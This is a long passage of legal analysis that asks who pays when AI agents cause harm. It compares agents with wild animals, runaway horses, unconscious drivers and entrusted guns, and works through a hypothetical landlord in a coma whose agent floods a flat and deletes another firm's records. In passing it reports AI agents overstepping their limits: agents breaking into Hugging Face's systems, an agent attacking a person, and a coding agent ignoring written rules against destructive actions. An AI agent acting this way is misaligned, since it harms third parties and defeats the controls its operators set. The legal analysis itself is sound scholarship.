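Not every legislature makes owners strictly liable for straying livestock. According to the Illinois Courts' jury instructions, a state statute makes owners pay for damage done by livestock running at large, unless the owner took reasonable care to restrain the animals and did not know they were out. A farmer in a coma whose fence was sound would therefore owe nothing for damage done by a cow on the road. But if the cow broke through a neighbour's good fence, another Illinois statute would make the farmer strictly liable.

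### The sleeping bear and the donkey on the interstate

Under the *Restatement (Second)*, strict liability covers only harm from the dangerous traits that make an animal wild. If a tame bear mauls someone on the road, its keeper pays, however careful he was. If the bear escapes and falls asleep on the road, and a careful driver runs into it on a dark night, the keeper pays only if he was negligent in letting it out, because a sleeping bear endangers traffic in the same way as a fallen tree. England's Animals Act goes further and makes the keeper of an elephant pay even if the elephant merely stumbles into someone.

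*Byram* shows how this limit can leave a victim without compensation. In July 1981, Ray Byram's truck hit a pet donkey that belonged to Peter Main's daughter and had wandered onto Interstate 95 in Orono, Maine. On a first appeal, the court found enough evidence about Main's fence for a jury to consider whether he was negligent. Byram then added a strict liability claim, and the parties agreed to drop the negligence claim permanently. He won $27,483.52 but lost it on the second appeal. The court held that strict liability for straying livestock protects a landowner's right to exclusive control of his land, and nobody has such a right over a public highway. Since the donkey was not a wild animal either, Byram could have recovered only in negligence, the claim he had dropped.

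A victim's own situation can also take him outside strict liability. Under the newer *Restatement*, a zoo is strictly liable if its tiger escapes and injures people who live nearby. A visitor injured by the same tiger must prove negligence, because she came near it for her own benefit. According to the Illinois Courts, the keeper may have a defence against a trespasser, against someone who knowingly took the risk, or if the law required him to keep the animal. A careless victim also recovers less. In *Isaacs v. Powell* (1972), a Florida court rejected liability that ignores the victim's own fault. It still imposed strict liability, because Florida already did so for dogs and it would be odd to treat a tiger's owner more leniently than a dog's.

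### Good reasons, narrow rules

The American Law Institute's lawyers offered six reasons for these rules, and Simons examined each. Two concern the keeper's incentives to take care and to consider whether to have a tiger at all. Two compare the keeper with the victim. A man with a tiger imposes a risk on his neighbours that they do not impose on him, and he gets a benefit that they do not share. The remaining reasons are that the keeper alone caused the harm and that the community thinks the rule fair.

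Simons thinks that all of these have some force except the claim that the keeper alone caused the harm. His counterexample is a driver who has a heart attack and hits a pedestrian. The driver is as much the sole cause as any keeper, but Simons thinks he should not be strictly liable, and courts agree. As in Mara's case, the driver is incapacitated, but this helps him only because negligence law governs driving. It would not help him if he had been leading a bear down the street when his heart failed.

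Simons points out that the other reasons would also justify strict liability in many cases where courts refuse it. Courts exempt activities in common use, on the theory that everyone imposes the risk on everyone else, but drivers impose risks on pedestrians who never drive. Gas mains count as common because most homes have a connection, although one company runs them. Any dog could bite, and its owner gets companionship from it that the person bitten does not, but the common law still requires proof for strict liability that the owner knew it was dangerous. Taken to their conclusion, the reasons would also justify strict liability to passers-by hit by a ball from a golf course or run over by an ambulance on its way to save someone else.

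He suggests that the reasons may never have been meant to be enough on their own, and that the Institute starts from what courts have decided and looks for justifications afterwards. He also suspects that judges accept strict liability more easily when its burden is light.

So an advocate of strict liability for AI agents has to show why they belong with tigers and dynamite in the small group of things to which courts apply it, or persuade a legislature to put them there. Showing that agents impose unshared risks for private benefit is not enough, because many things do and courts leave most of them to negligence.

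### Tigers, trespassing cattle and dynamite

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, makes the most direct comparison between AI and wild animals. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Douglas), an interview for an insurance magazine, she describes three camps, which would treat AI as a product, apply ordinary negligence, or impose strict liability. She favors strict liability, though she admits this view is not popular. If your tiger gets out and bites someone, you are liable whatever precautions you took. She would treat AI the same way, because its opacity makes it hard to say what a defendant should have foreseen or which decision led to the harm.

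Lior's *The AI Accident Network* revives the idea of unshared risk and adapts it to a networked economy. Her *AI Strict Liability Vis-À-Vis AI Monopolization* urges legislators to adopt strict liability and points to insurance in answer to the worry that it would crush small companies. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior 2020) also compares AI with employees. But she does not think strict liability for AI should last forever. She expects safety features and public acceptance to eventually bring AI back under negligence, as happened with cars.

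Gregory Keating (2024) argues in *Pouring New Wine into Old Skins* that since a driverless car has no moral agency, responsibility for an accident "can only run through" the car and must end with somebody else. He suggests strict liability resembling the old rule for animal trespass, and treats who should bear it as the fundamental question. His reasoning is close to the reasoning McKusick described, in which the cow's trespass was the owner's.

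The rule for straying livestock is a slightly awkward analogy for cars, because most car accidents happen on public roads, where liability under it is not strict. It better fits the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because a company has much the same claim to exclusive control of its servers as a farmer has to his field. Under the trespass rule, Hugging Face would not have to show which of OpenAI's missed alarms amounted to negligence.

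Tilley, in *Just Strict Liability*, comes closest to making absence itself the reason for liability. Tilley argues that people owe one another a kind of attention that only a human can give. Someone who delegates a task to an instrument that cannot perceive or respond as a human would gives up that attention, and so should pay for the harm even if delegating was reasonable. The argument suits a landlord who lets software deal with her tenants, but it would be less persuasive for an agent that compresses files overnight, where there was little human attention to give up.

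Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School prefers the comparison with dynamite. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) appeared eight days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) had already argued for the same legal category on the ground that AI's creators admit they do not know what it can do. Porcaro's argument is narrower. Developers themselves report that their models are getting better at hacking and that no safeguard is perfect, so some risk to other people's systems remains however careful everyone is. People who blast rock or handle nuclear waste also create a risk that care cannot remove, and they must pay for the damage whatever precautions they took. Porcaro would make the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable.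 Judges and juries would then not have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what counts as reasonable care.

He concedes that the case is not a "slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, and a hacking agent mostly steals data or costs people money. Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* is a further obstacle, because it treats an activity as abnormally dangerous only if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Chatbots and coding agents are now at least as familiar as many activities that courts have called common, and Simons records that even the transport of dangerous chemicals has failed this test.

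Porcaro also calls the OpenAI incident a perfect example, which seems doubtful. Liability for blasting is meant for the danger that remains after reasonable care. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and missed several warnings, so a court might well find ordinary negligence. But very few firms test a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off, so that kind of testing is a much better candidate for section 20 than AI in general. Porcaro suggests that state legislatures could adopt the rule, which looks more promising than waiting for a judge to stretch the doctrine.

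### Most agents are not tigers

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, gives three reasons against strict liability for all AI harms. First, AI is not one activity, and a treadmill with AI is far less dangerous than a demolition robot. Second, negligence and product liability have handled new technologies before, specific legislation can address potentially catastrophic uses, and insurance covers many losses not caused by a legal wrong. Third, no existing theory of tort would justify one liability system for harm caused by AI and another for the same harm caused by other means.

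The first point is a strong objection to any rule for "AI", but a weaker one to the tiger rule, which already sorts animals by species. The law can hold tiger owners strictly liable without doing the same to goldfish owners. Agents are harder to sort this way, because an agent's danger depends largely on what someone has connected it to. The same model might draft emails in one office and run a boiler in another.

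Keating has at least the start of an answer to the third point. A careless human driver can be blamed, but there may be nobody to blame when software drives the same way. That is a reason to treat the two differently, though it supports holding somebody liable for the software's mistakes, but perhaps not for harm that a careful human would also have caused.

A related objection is that most AI agents, like most dogs, do little harm. The newer *Restatement* leaves ordinary pets out of the strict rule because so many people own dogs and cats that the modest risks are largely mutual. As agents spread, the same will be true of them, at least among people who use them. But many American states have overridden the common law and made owners pay for a dog's first bite. If agents rarely do harm, strict liability for them will also rarely cost anyone much. Simons suspects that courts and legislatures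 accept strict rules when the burden is modest, which would favour the victims here. The mutual-risk argument is also weak when the victim has no agent of her own.

### What Mara would owe

If the law treated Mara's agent like a wild animal, her coma would not affect her liability. She would owe the tenant $30,000 because she chose to have the agent run the building and it opened the valve. The tenant would not have to show that a conscious Mara would have caught the flood in time, so it would not matter whether the water ran for ten minutes or two days. The result would be the same in the variant where she knew about an earlier mistake. Under the principle of section 510, the accident that put her in hospital would not excuse her either.

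She would still not be strictly liable for harm unrelated to what makes an agent dangerous. If the small computer that runs it fell off a shelf onto a plumber's foot, the case would be like that of the sleeping bear, and the plumber would have to prove that someone had put the computer there carelessly.

The neighbouring firm's claim for $40,000 is much weaker. Sections 20 to 22 cover only physical harm, and it is uncertain whether a court would treat deleted booking records as damaged property or as a purely financial loss. Against the tenant, Mara could argue instead that he is like the visitor to the zoo, because he gets his heating from the agent, whereas the firm got nothing from it. He could reply that he rented a flat and had no say in what controlled the boiler. Most courts would probably accept that reply. The tenant, who had some connection with the agent, would then recover in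 full, while the firm, which had none, may get nothing, which would be an odd result.

Naming a substitute would not free Mara from liability, because Section 22 covers owners as well as possessors. A friend who took charge of the agent while she was unconscious might also become strictly liable as its possessor. This is a worse version of Rabbi Yohanan's worry about stewards, since the friend could do everything right and still have to pay. Any law that classed agents as wild animals would need to exempt unpaid substitutes, or few people would agree to be one.

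## The person in charge answers for earlier carelessness: unattended horses and unconscious drivers

Someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does even if every choice he made was sensible. When most other things get out of control, courts ask whether someone was careless. A person cannot be careless while asleep or unconscious, so courts look at what he did earlier. A driver who dozes off, for example, was wrong to keep driving when he felt tired. Carelessness before supervision became impossible is called prior fault, and Roman jurists were already holding people liable for it in the second century.

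### The mule-driver who was too weak

The *Digest* is a collection of Roman jurists' writings that the emperor Justinian published in 533. In a passage translated in Scott's *The Digest or Pandects* (1932), Gaius discusses a mule-driver who loses control of his team, which crushes somebody else's slave. If the driver could not hold the mules because he lacked skill, he was liable for negligence. Gaius said the same of a driver who lacked strength. He seems to have expected readers to find this harsh, because he justified it by saying that nobody should take on a task if he knows, or ought to know, that his weakness will make it dangerous to others.

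This driver is awake, in his place and presumably pulling as hard as he can, so his fault was taking the job. Ulpian reasoned the same way about a man who drops a heavy load on a slave. The man was at fault because he was free not to carry so much. *The nature of the mule* (2022) examines why the jurists counted mule-drivers as skilled workers. That is less obvious for a mule-driver than for a surgeon, and starting an AI agent does not feel like skilled work either.

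The jurists did not hold people liable if they had made no earlier choice that could be criticised. Ulpian agreed that an insane person is not liable for the damage he does, because he cannot be negligent, and compared such damage to that done by an animal or a tile falling from a roof. Alfenus excused muleteers who abandoned a cart because the mules had shied and the men feared being crushed, though the victim could still sue the mules' owner.

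Carelessness could also shift liability from the owner to someone else. If a vicious dog broke away from the person leading it and bit a passer-by, the victim could normally sue the owner. But if someone else could have held the dog more securely, or nobody should have led it through that place, the person leading it had to pay instead.

### A wagon with nobody on it

In *Dennery v. Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co.* (1911), a New Jersey appeal court had to decide what a jury may infer just from the fact that a wagon has no driver. Robert Dennery sued the company over an accident with a runaway horse and wagon. The horse was young, and the company's driver was using it for the first time that day. He had stopped at the gates of a railway crossing, where an engine was shunting a freight train just in front of the horse. Before driving on, he removed the hitching-weight that kept the horse from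 moving off, then walked back to check the rear of the wagon. The train or its engine made a noise, and the horse turned and ran. The driver said he had been beside the wagon with the reins within reach, but he never got hold of them.

Dennery did not have to prove any of this. The court held that, as everyone knows, horses are safe on public streets only with a reasonably competent driver. An unattended horse and wagon on a street therefore creates a prima facie presumption that the owner was negligent, unless he can explain it. This presumption lets the victim get his case to a jury without evidence of what happened before the horse bolted, which the company's employees are much more likely to have.

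It made no difference that the horse was running, because the court thought that a horse without a driver would soon run anyway. Horses naturally flee from strange sights and sounds. The company had made its horse useful by training it to rely on a driver instead of its instincts. When such a horse notices that its driver is gone, it becomes "doubly confused and timid" and runs from things that seemed harmless while he was there.

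The company also argued that Dennery had not proved it owned the wagon. The court held that the company's name painted on the side was enough to infer that the company owned the wagon and that its employee was in control of it. From the driver's explanation, a jury could well find him careless for taking off the weight before he checked the back of the wagon, when he had every reason to expect a frightening noise. All thirteen judges voted to uphold the judgment for Dennery.

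An owner could escape liability if the horses got loose for some reason other than carelessness. On the evening of New Year's Day 1864, two horses that had come loose from a New York streetcar ran over Elizabeth Unger. In *Unger v. Forty-Second Street & Grand Street Ferry R.R.* (1873), the New York Court of Appeals agreed that loose, unattended horses were evidence of negligence. But Unger lost because the driver and a police officer had testified, without contradiction, that two drunk men grabbed the horses, hit one on the head and pulled the reins out of the driver's hands. She had also argued that a pin would have fastened the horses to the car more securely. The court answered that the company had used the ordinary method and that a crew might need to detach the horses quickly in an emergency.

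In *Wasmuth v. Butler* (1895), the New York Supreme Court held that a woman thrown from her wagon by a runaway horse did not have to prove that the horse was vicious, as she would under the scienter rule. A man delivering newspapers had left the horse untied in the street, gone into a building and shut the door behind him. The horse took fright and ran into her wagon. The driver's employer argued that she had to prove viciousness, but the court replied that she was complaining about the driver's fault, not the horse's, and that it was almost proverbial that no horse is safe to leave untied.

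### When somebody else sets it off

English courts extended the same reasoning to harm set off by a third person. In *Lynch v Nurdin* (1841), a servant left a horse and cart in a street where children were playing. One child climbed on the wheel, others disturbed the horse, and the child on the wheel was hurt. The court approved the trial judge's decision to let the jury decide whether the servant was negligent. Lord Denman, who decided the monkey case five years later, said in a passage quoted in *Cooke v Midland Great Western Railway Company of Ireland* that it is negligent to leave a dangerous thing where it is "extremely probable" that somebody will wrongly set it in motion and injure a third person.

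The victim might even be a rescuer. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), as the legal research service Alexi summarises it, a constable inside a police station saw two runaway horses pulling a van down a street full of people. He rushed out and was injured stopping them. The court held that the owners' servant had been negligent in leaving the horses in a busy street, and that the owners should have expected someone to try to stop them.

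A machine that stays where it is left is different from a horse. Commercial Motor's *Leaving a Lorry Unattended* (1915) reported an appeal about a steam lorry that three men had left out of gear outside a Portsmouth pub while they put beer in the cellar. One soldier climbed up and failed to start it, and another pulled three levers and drove it into the plaintiff. The plaintiff's lawyer argued that Portsmouth, like a university town, always had people about who were ready to play pranks. The judges were not persuaded, because moving the lorry took four separate operations and there was no evidence that anything of the kind had happened before. Mr Justice Avery said that everyone knows a horse may start off by itself, but that the lorry would not have moved unless someone interfered with it.

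A car left with its key in the ignition falls between the horse and the steam lorry. It will not drive away by itself, but a thief needs only to turn the key, and theft is easier to foresee than soldiers meddling with a steam engine. American courts have disagreed about whether the owner is liable to someone the thief runs over, and where the owner left the car can matter a good deal.

An AI agent with a list of tasks to complete is like the horse, because it may do something new at any moment without anyone touching it. An agent that does nothing until somebody instructs it is like the lorry, and saving its password on a shared computer is like leaving the key in the ignition. A principal who leaves for a month has much more reason to worry about the first kind of agent.

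### Drivers who fall asleep or black out

Sometimes the person in charge of a horse was on the wagon but asleep. In April 1915, magistrates in Hertfordshire fined Henry Walker for this twice. The Hertfordshire Mercury's *A sleepy driver* (1915) reported that a constable had found him in the bottom of a van just after midnight, and that the horse had narrowly missed a tram. *Asleep at the reins*, published in the same newspaper a week later, described a second occasion, at four in the morning, when he had a sack around his head, the reins were loose and the front horse was wandering all over the road. He told the constable that he was not asleep. He already had 23 convictions, though the newspaper did not say what for. Neither article mentioned an injury, so the fines were for the risk alone.

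Civil courts are also hard on sleeping drivers. In *Breunig v. American Family Insurance* (1970), the Wisconsin Supreme Court restated the state's rule that a driver who falls asleep is negligent as a matter of law, because drowsiness always gives some warning. A heart attack or stroke may come without warning. Under section 11 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a driver suddenly incapacitated by illness is negligent only if he could reasonably have foreseen it. Whether he could have foreseen it depends on how often he had been incapacitated before and in what circumstances, how well his treatment could be expected to control the illness, and what his doctor had told him.

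In *Brant v. Shaw* (2025), the Washington Court of Appeals revived a claim that the trial judge had dismissed, because a driver who relies on a blackout must prove that he could not have foreseen it. James Shaw, a doctor, had a stroke on the day in March 2022 when he drove into the back of Erin Brant's car at a red light in Spokane. He had suffered two warning strokes, in 2016 and 2021. Five days before the crash, his doctor had diagnosed an irregular heartbeat and prescribed a drug to prevent clots, but Shaw took the first dose only on the morning of the crash. His doctors had never told him not to drive. Shaw also recalled hearing the crash, which weakened his argument that he was unconscious when it happened.

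Brant made one argument that matters for AI agents, that it should be enough for the collision to fall within a general field of danger Shaw ought to have anticipated. The court rejected it because the question in these cases is whether the driver could have foreseen one very specific event, his own loss of consciousness.

A driver who knows he is ill can still avoid liability if he has managed the illness well. In *Hammontree v. Jenner* (California Court of Appeal, 1971), Thomas Jenner had an epileptic seizure while driving home from work in 1967 and crashed through the wall of a bicycle shop, injuring Maxine Hammontree. Medication had controlled his epilepsy since 1955, his doctor thought it safe for him to drive, and the licensing authority received regular reports on his condition. The Hammontrees withdrew their negligence claim and asked for strict liability. They lost, as Ray Byram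 did when he asked for strict liability after his truck hit the donkey.

A driver who does not know he is ill has an even better defence. In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (decided in 1997, reported in 1998), a lorry driver crashed into a shop because an undiagnosed tumour was starving his brain of glucose. He had been in two minor incidents earlier that day. The English Court of Appeal judged him against a competent driver who did not know that he might be ill, and held that he was not negligent. Lord Justice Leggatt said that any other standard would amount to strict liability. The court doubted *Roberts v Ramsbottom* (1980), which had made a driver liable after a stroke because he still had some control of the car.

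But the lack of a diagnosis does not always protect a driver from liability. Carrier Management (2023) reported a Massachusetts appeal over a driver with untreated sleep apnoea who lost consciousness because of it and hit a bus. The court held that he might be liable if he should have known of the risk, even though no doctor had diagnosed the condition or told him not to drive.

*Breunig* is probably the limit of what can count as forewarning. Erma Veith was driving home one morning in January 1966 when she came to believe that God had taken hold of the steering wheel. She saw Phillip Breunig's truck coming and accelerated, because she thought she could fly like Batman. The court agreed with her insurer that sudden insanity should excuse a driver as a heart attack does, if she had no warning. But it upheld the jury's finding that she did have warning. She had been having visions since the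 previous August and believed that God had chosen her to survive the end of the world. A jury could infer that someone with these beliefs might expect God to take over her driving too, although her psychiatrist testified that she had no forewarning and two jurors saw no evidence of any.

Basing liability on earlier carelessness also makes it easier to sue the estate of someone who has died. In *McCall v. Wilder* (1995), the Tennessee Supreme Court held that a driver who knew of an incapacitating disorder could be liable if a prudent person would have foreseen an accident. The plaintiff sued the dead driver's estate, alleging that he had been careless in deciding to drive. By the same reasoning, if a principal set up an agent badly and then died, her estate could be liable for harm the agent did after her death, because she was careless while she was alive.

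### Horses, driverless cars and negligence for AI

King (2018), in *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, argues that horse accidents are the best model for accidents with driverless cars, better than comparisons with elevators, autopilots or human beings. Horses and driverless cars both perceive the world, sometimes misunderstand it, and then do something dangerous that the person in charge did not intend. Ordinary people also own both, and can lend or lease them to others. An article in the National Law Review illustrates his argument with two accidents. In a 1960 Kentucky case, a truck's noise frightened a horse on the roadside, and the horse galloped into the street. In the other accident, a Tesla failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky and drove into it.

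The comparison between a driverless car and a horse is a good one, but it does not settle who pays, because there are several rules for horses. The Henleys were liable for their bolting horse although nobody had shown that they were careless. The streetcar company in *Unger* was not liable for its bolting horses, because it had a good explanation.

Courts also cannot simply copy the presumption in *Dennery*, because it depends on a wagon needing a driver, and a driverless car is built to operate without one. Keating points out that federal regulators accepted almost ten years ago that the car's software can count as its driver, and on that view a car with an empty driver's seat still has a driver. Most AI agents are also normally used without the principal present, so the principal's absence is poor evidence of carelessness.

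Bad behaviour is better evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), proposes a "malfunction doctrine" for the large general-purpose models on which most agents run. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly falls short of the safety that people may legitimately expect, the victim should be able to take a claim against the developer to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The doctrine would treat AI as *Dennery* treated runaway horses. The victim shows that the model or horse did something it should never do, and the company, which has the records, has to explain.

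The proposal is part of a qualified defence of negligence by Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, against scholars who prefer strict liability or product liability. He argues that negligence is flexible enough for models that can do almost anything, and that it takes better account of the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for all the harm its model did but receive only part of the benefit, so it might hold back a model that was worth releasing. He would also extend the developer's duty of care to cover economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. This might help Scott Shambaugh, whose loss was hard to value in money.

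Ramakrishnan also admits a serious drawback. A developer that investigates its model's dangers creates evidence that it knew of them, so the threat of lawsuits discourages it from looking and from publishing what it finds. Because most of what the public knows about these dangers comes from developers, he concludes that regulation before release is also urgently needed.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) defends existing tort law on economic grounds. He thinks AI agents mostly resemble traditional products and that the law needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul. For example, it is often hard to prove that an AI system caused a particular loss, but courts already face this difficulty when a patient might have died whatever the doctor did. He also distinguishes a person who chooses to rely on an AI system from a patient who does not know the hospital is using one. This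 distinction fits the landlord case well, since the neighbouring firm had no say in Mara's choice of agent.

Under these ideas, a user's liability for an AI agent depends mostly on how he set it up. The driver in *Dennery* took off the hitching-weight before he walked to the back of the wagon. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh did something similar when he told it to respond to comments without asking him. An agent that checks with its user before risky steps relies on him much as the horse relied on its driver. If he tells it to stop checking, or lets it go ahead when he does not answer, he should expect worse decisions.

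PocketOS is a harder case because it had written instructions against destructive actions. But the access it had set up reached its live data, and an agent can ignore a written instruction, just as a horse can ignore a command to stand still.

### When nobody was careless

The main objection to negligence is that victims go uncompensated when everyone has been careful. Maxine Hammontree was working in her own shop when a car came through the wall, and she recovered nothing from the driver. In *Bashi v. Wodarz* (1996), the California Court of Appeal quoted the rule that between an innocent passenger and an innocent driver who faints, the passenger "must suffer".

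American courts, by contrast, have traditionally held permanently insane people liable for the harm they cause. The court in *Breunig* gave three reasons: a loss that must fall on one of two innocent people should fall on the one who caused it, relatives with an interest in the insane person's estate will have a motive to restrain him, and nobody will gain by pretending to be insane. The second reason also applies to AI agents. If Mara's estate has to pay for what her agent does while she is unconscious, whoever expects to inherit has a good reason to stop the agent.

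Juries seem to be moved by this objection. The jury in *Breunig* asked the judge whether Breunig would get no compensation if it found Veith not negligent. It then found her negligent on evidence that the Supreme Court conceded might not be strong. The trial judge had said in private that the insurance company should have paid the claim. When juries bend the negligence rule in this way, it compensates more victims than it appears to, but unpredictably, and the finding of fault may be unfair to the defendant.

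The presumption of negligence narrows the gap more openly, because a defendant who has to explain an accident will sometimes fail even if he was careful. But in *Unger*, two credible witnesses were enough to rebut the presumption, so the woman whom the horses had run over had no remedy.

The Hammontrees argued that insurers should cover such losses under strict liability, as they do for defective products. The court refused. It said manufacturers and retailers should bear the cost of injuries from defects because they are in the business of distributing goods to the public, whereas Jenner was only driving home. It added that creating a new system for compensating accident victims was a job for the legislature. The court's distinction between sellers and drivers would protect Mara, who is a user, but not the company that sells the agent to thousands of landlords and can spread the cost over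 all of them. So the objection seems a stronger reason to make sellers strictly liable than users like Mara.

The problem is also more serious for AI than for horses. When a horse ran away, its driver had often been careless with a weight or the reins. An AI agent may go wrong even though its developer tested it well, its deployer configured it sensibly and its user gave it an ordinary task. If that turns out to be common, many victims will get no compensation under negligence law.

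### What Mara set up before the accident

Mara's case differs from that of a driver who has an unforeseeable heart attack, although the two look similar at first. Section 11 is about what people do while incapacitated, and Mara did nothing while she was unconscious; the agent opened the valve. Her relevant conduct was setting up the agent and leaving it to run, which she did while she was healthy.

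The tenant and the firm therefore do not have to show that Mara could have foreseen her coma. *Brant* made a driver's liability depend on whether he could foresee a blackout, because a healthy driver controls his car the whole time. But Mara slept every night and presumably went on holiday, so she could foresee that her agent would run for long periods with nobody watching. The question is whether she took reasonable precautions for those periods and, if not, whether they would have prevented the losses.

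| Precaution | Flood on day three | Deletion on day five |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic limit on the water flow | Prevented or much smaller | No effect |
| A neighbour whom the tenant can call | Shortened, if it lasted more than an hour or so | Prevented, if the neighbour switched the agent off |
| The agent stops making changes after a day without a reply from Mara | Prevented | Prevented |
| No access to other firms' records | No effect | Prevented |

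Stopping the agent after a day without a reply is the most useful of these, because it would have prevented the whole $70,000 loss even if nobody had noticed that something was wrong. A landlord cannot just turn off the heating in January, so the system would have to fall back on a simple thermostat. If the agent's settings offered this option and Mara ignored it, a court might well find her negligent. If they did not, the claim against the company that deployed the agent looks stronger than the claim against her. The firm should probably ask why an agent that ran Mara's heating and bookings had any access to the firm's records.

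None of these cases establishes a general duty on business owners to plan for their own incapacity, and a court would be unlikely to expect a healthy landlord with one small building to arrange for a nine-day coma. It would not need to, because ordinary arrangements for a fortnight's holiday would have covered the coma too. A court might expect more if she had warning that she could be incapacitated. In *ADZ v ZVZ* (2010), the New Zealand Disputes Tribunal held a diabetic driver responsible for a collision because he could have avoided driving, arranged for someone else to take him home, or checked his blood sugar and eaten something. A landlord with severe epilepsy or a scheduled operation could likewise pause the agent or hand it to someone else.

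In the variant, Mara's knowledge of the earlier valve error strengthens the tenant's claim but does not settle it. A court could adapt the factors it uses for ill drivers and ask how often and in what circumstances the agent had gone wrong, whether the repair could be expected to work, and what the supplier had advised. If the supplier had fixed the fault and told Mara that the agent was safe, her position would be much like that of Jenner, whose doctor thought he could drive. If she had done nothing, she would be more like Henry Walker, and the tenant should recover his $30,000.

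Even if Mara was careless, the firm would still have difficulty recovering its $40,000, because courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss in negligence. Ramakrishnan's extension of the duty of care would help, since it would be a serious wrong for a person to delete a stranger's business records on purpose. But the proposal concerns developers, so the firm would have to use it against the company that built the model.

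## The lender answers for choosing an unfit user: fire, guns and cars

People can be careless about whom they let drive, as well as about their own driving. Suppose a man lends his car to a friend he knows is drunk and then goes to bed. The friend hits a pedestrian while the man is asleep, but the man was careless when he handed over the keys. Modern lawyers call this negligent entrustment. The rabbis dealt with an early form of the problem, in which the dangerous thing was fire, and they were surprisingly lenient toward the person who handed it over.

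### Coals, flames and shepherds

*Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 6 Mishnah 4* covers fires that spread after someone sends a burning object with a messenger. If the messenger was a deaf-mute, an insane person or a minor, no human court can make the sender pay, but he is liable "according to the laws of Heaven". If the messenger was competent, the messenger must pay and the sender owes nothing.

A Talmudic passage on Sefaria makes several other people liable to Heaven, including someone who hires false witnesses and someone who breaks down a fence so that a neighbour's animal gets out. The translation adds that it would be proper for them to pay. But the victim of the fire could not make the sender pay, nor could he collect from the messenger, who, like the incompetent owner of an ox, had no legal obligations.

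Maimonides, who codified Jewish law in the twelfth century, kept this exemption narrow. According to *Fire Damage*, a translation of his chapter on the subject, it applies only if the sender handed over a coal and the messenger fanned it into a flame. A coal normally goes out before it sets anything alight. A sender who hands over a flame must pay, because his own act caused the damage.

So liability depends partly on what the thing would do if the messenger did nothing. This may also explain why the rabbis were stricter about animals, since sheep, like flames, can do damage without anyone's help. An owner who hands his sheep to a deaf-mute, an insane person or a minor is liable if they get out and do damage. But if he gives them to a shepherd, the shepherd "enters in his place" and becomes liable instead. The shepherd takes on this liability by accepting the job, unlike the steward, whom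 a court appointed to hear warnings.

An AI agent resembles the incompetent messenger, because if the person who sent it is also exempt, nobody pays for the damage. Maimonides' distinction between a coal and a flame gives a better result. Permission to draft payments that a human must approve is like a coal, because it does no damage unless somebody acts. Under the Mishnah, whoever fans a fire is liable, which here would be the person who approves the payment. Permission to send money without approval is like a flame, and the person who gave it should expect to pay for the damage.

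### A gun with the priming removed

In *Dixon v Bell* (1816), Bell kept a gun loaded with printing types in the house where he lodged because there had been several robberies nearby. After leaving the house, he sent his servant, a girl of thirteen or fourteen, to fetch the gun. He asked the landlord to take out the priming, the small amount of powder that sets off the main charge. The landlord did so and told the girl. She put the gun down in the kitchen, soon picked it up again, pointed it in play at Dixon's son, who was eight or nine, and pulled the trigger. The shot destroyed the boy's right eye and knocked out two of his teeth.

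Dixon won £100. Bell's lawyer asked for a new trial, arguing that Bell had taken every precaution anyone could expect of him. Lord Ellenborough called it a hard case but refused. He reasoned that Bell had made the gun dangerous when he loaded it, so he had to make it harmless again by firing it or drawing out the charge. Mr Justice Bayley pointed out that some grains of powder might have escaped through the touch-hole, where the priming goes, even after the landlord had removed the rest.

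Dixon had complained that the girl was too young for the errand, but the judges' reasons were almost entirely about the gun. Bell thought he had sent her for a gun that was safe to carry, but it could still fire.

PocketOS's written rules for its coding agent were like removing the priming from Bell's gun but leaving the charge in. The equivalent of drawing the charge would have been to take away the agent's access to the live data. Crane did not know the agent had that access, however, whereas Bell knew his gun was loaded.

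### The modern tort

American courts usually start from two sections of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under section 308, it is negligent to let someone else use a thing, or engage in an activity, that one controls if one knows or should know that the person is likely to create an unreasonable risk to others. Section 390 makes people who supply a chattel (a movable object) liable for physical harm if they know or have reason to know that the user is likely to handle it dangerously "because of his youth, inexperience, or otherwise".

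In the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Cindy Lockhart, et al vs. Susan Carlyle* (2019), the judges listed four things that a victim must prove:

1. The user was incompetent, for example because of age, inexperience or habitual recklessness.
2. The lender knew this or had reason to know it.
3. The lender entrusted the thing to the user.
4. The lender's negligence combined with the user's conduct to cause the injury.

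The Kansas Supreme Court's list in *Martell v. Driscoll, et al* (2013) is nearly the same, but the user's incompetence itself must have caused the harm. If someone lends a car to an unlicensed teenager and a sound tyre bursts through no fault of the teenager's, the lender should not be liable in Kansas. The court also let the borrower sue for his own injuries, although he gets nothing if he was at least half to blame.

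A comment on section 390, which the Kansas court quoted, describes several kinds of unfit user. The user may belong to a group that is notoriously bad at handling the thing, or lack the necessary training. He may have used such things dangerously before, or be capable but inclined to misuse them. The lender can be liable even if the thing was in perfect condition.

Engstrom, Lahav and colleagues (2017), in *Soto Amicus Brief*, argued that these lists should not be applied rigidly. The thirteen law professors, including Keating, were supporting the families who sued the gun maker Bushmaster after the Sandy Hook school shooting. They argued that the tort is ordinary negligence in handing something over, and that the only question is whether the defendant took adequate precautions against the foreseeable risk. They pointed out that courts have applied it to a crane, a golf cart, a horse and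 a dog. The professors were arguing for one side, but the Colorado Supreme Court also described the doctrine as part of the general law of negligence in *Casebolt v. Cowan* (1992), and warned against a "rigid, formalistic analysis".

### Why going home does not help the lender

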